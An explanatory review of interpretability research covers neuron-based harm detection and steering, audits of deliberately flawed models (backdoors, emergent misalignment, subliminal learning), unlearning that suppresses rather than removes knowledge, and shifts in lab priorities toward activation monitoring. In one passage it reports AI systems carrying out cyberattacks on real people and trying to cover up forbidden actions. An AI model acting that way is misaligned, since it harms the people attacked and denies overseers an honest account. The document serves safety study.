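For safety, a neuron's usefulness matters more than whether it is clean. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models without labeled examples, using the texts that activate each neuron, its automated description and its J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled data.

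Trained classifiers can weight thousands of weak signals, but a few hand-picked neurons can't. Small sets of SAE latents similarly did worse than a linear probe. Neurons have an advantage when nobody has collected labels for a new kind of harm.

Adding neurons' output vectors to the activations steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a context-gated steering vector because it adds a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the context. Steering by hand adds the vector without using the gate. The method's success shows that the vectors have the expected effects, but it doesn't test the product that normally controls when the model uses them.

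Neurons were also useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with its original. Shone and Dunlap examined models that researchers had deliberately given flaws. Some had backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only after a trigger, some had emergent misalignment, and some had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, meaning from training data that seems unrelated to the trait. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. Shone and Dunlap also concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in original training, which fits the evidence that emergent misalignment strengthens personas the model already had.

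They also applied the method to unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Methods whose effects generalized seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor triggered by particular inputs. If so, whether the model reveals a fact depends on both the stored fact and whatever activates the suppression. A test based only on the model's answers would miss a suppressed fact.

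### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

The most ambitious goal of circuit tracing was to explain a whole model by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had largely moved away from this goal and now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior, along with basic research on how models think and generalize.

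One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could catch some of what the text leaves out.

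Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems by Claude and other AIs, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and what in the context led it to act. A partial explanation can answer such questions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' text descriptions did in audits of Claude Opus 4.6.

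Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, using experiments to measure progress.

The incidents and the decline in readable reasoning are reasons not to wait for a complete decomposition, but they aren't evidence that models are hard to decompose. The change affects which evidence researchers are likely to collect, because a monitor can succeed without anyone knowing whether the features it reads add or multiply. The harm-pressure study suggests that the distinction still matters when developers repair a behavior. Weakening the refusal feature restored the right answers, but that feature is also involved when the model sends people with symptoms to a doctor, so repairing one behavior could change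 the other.
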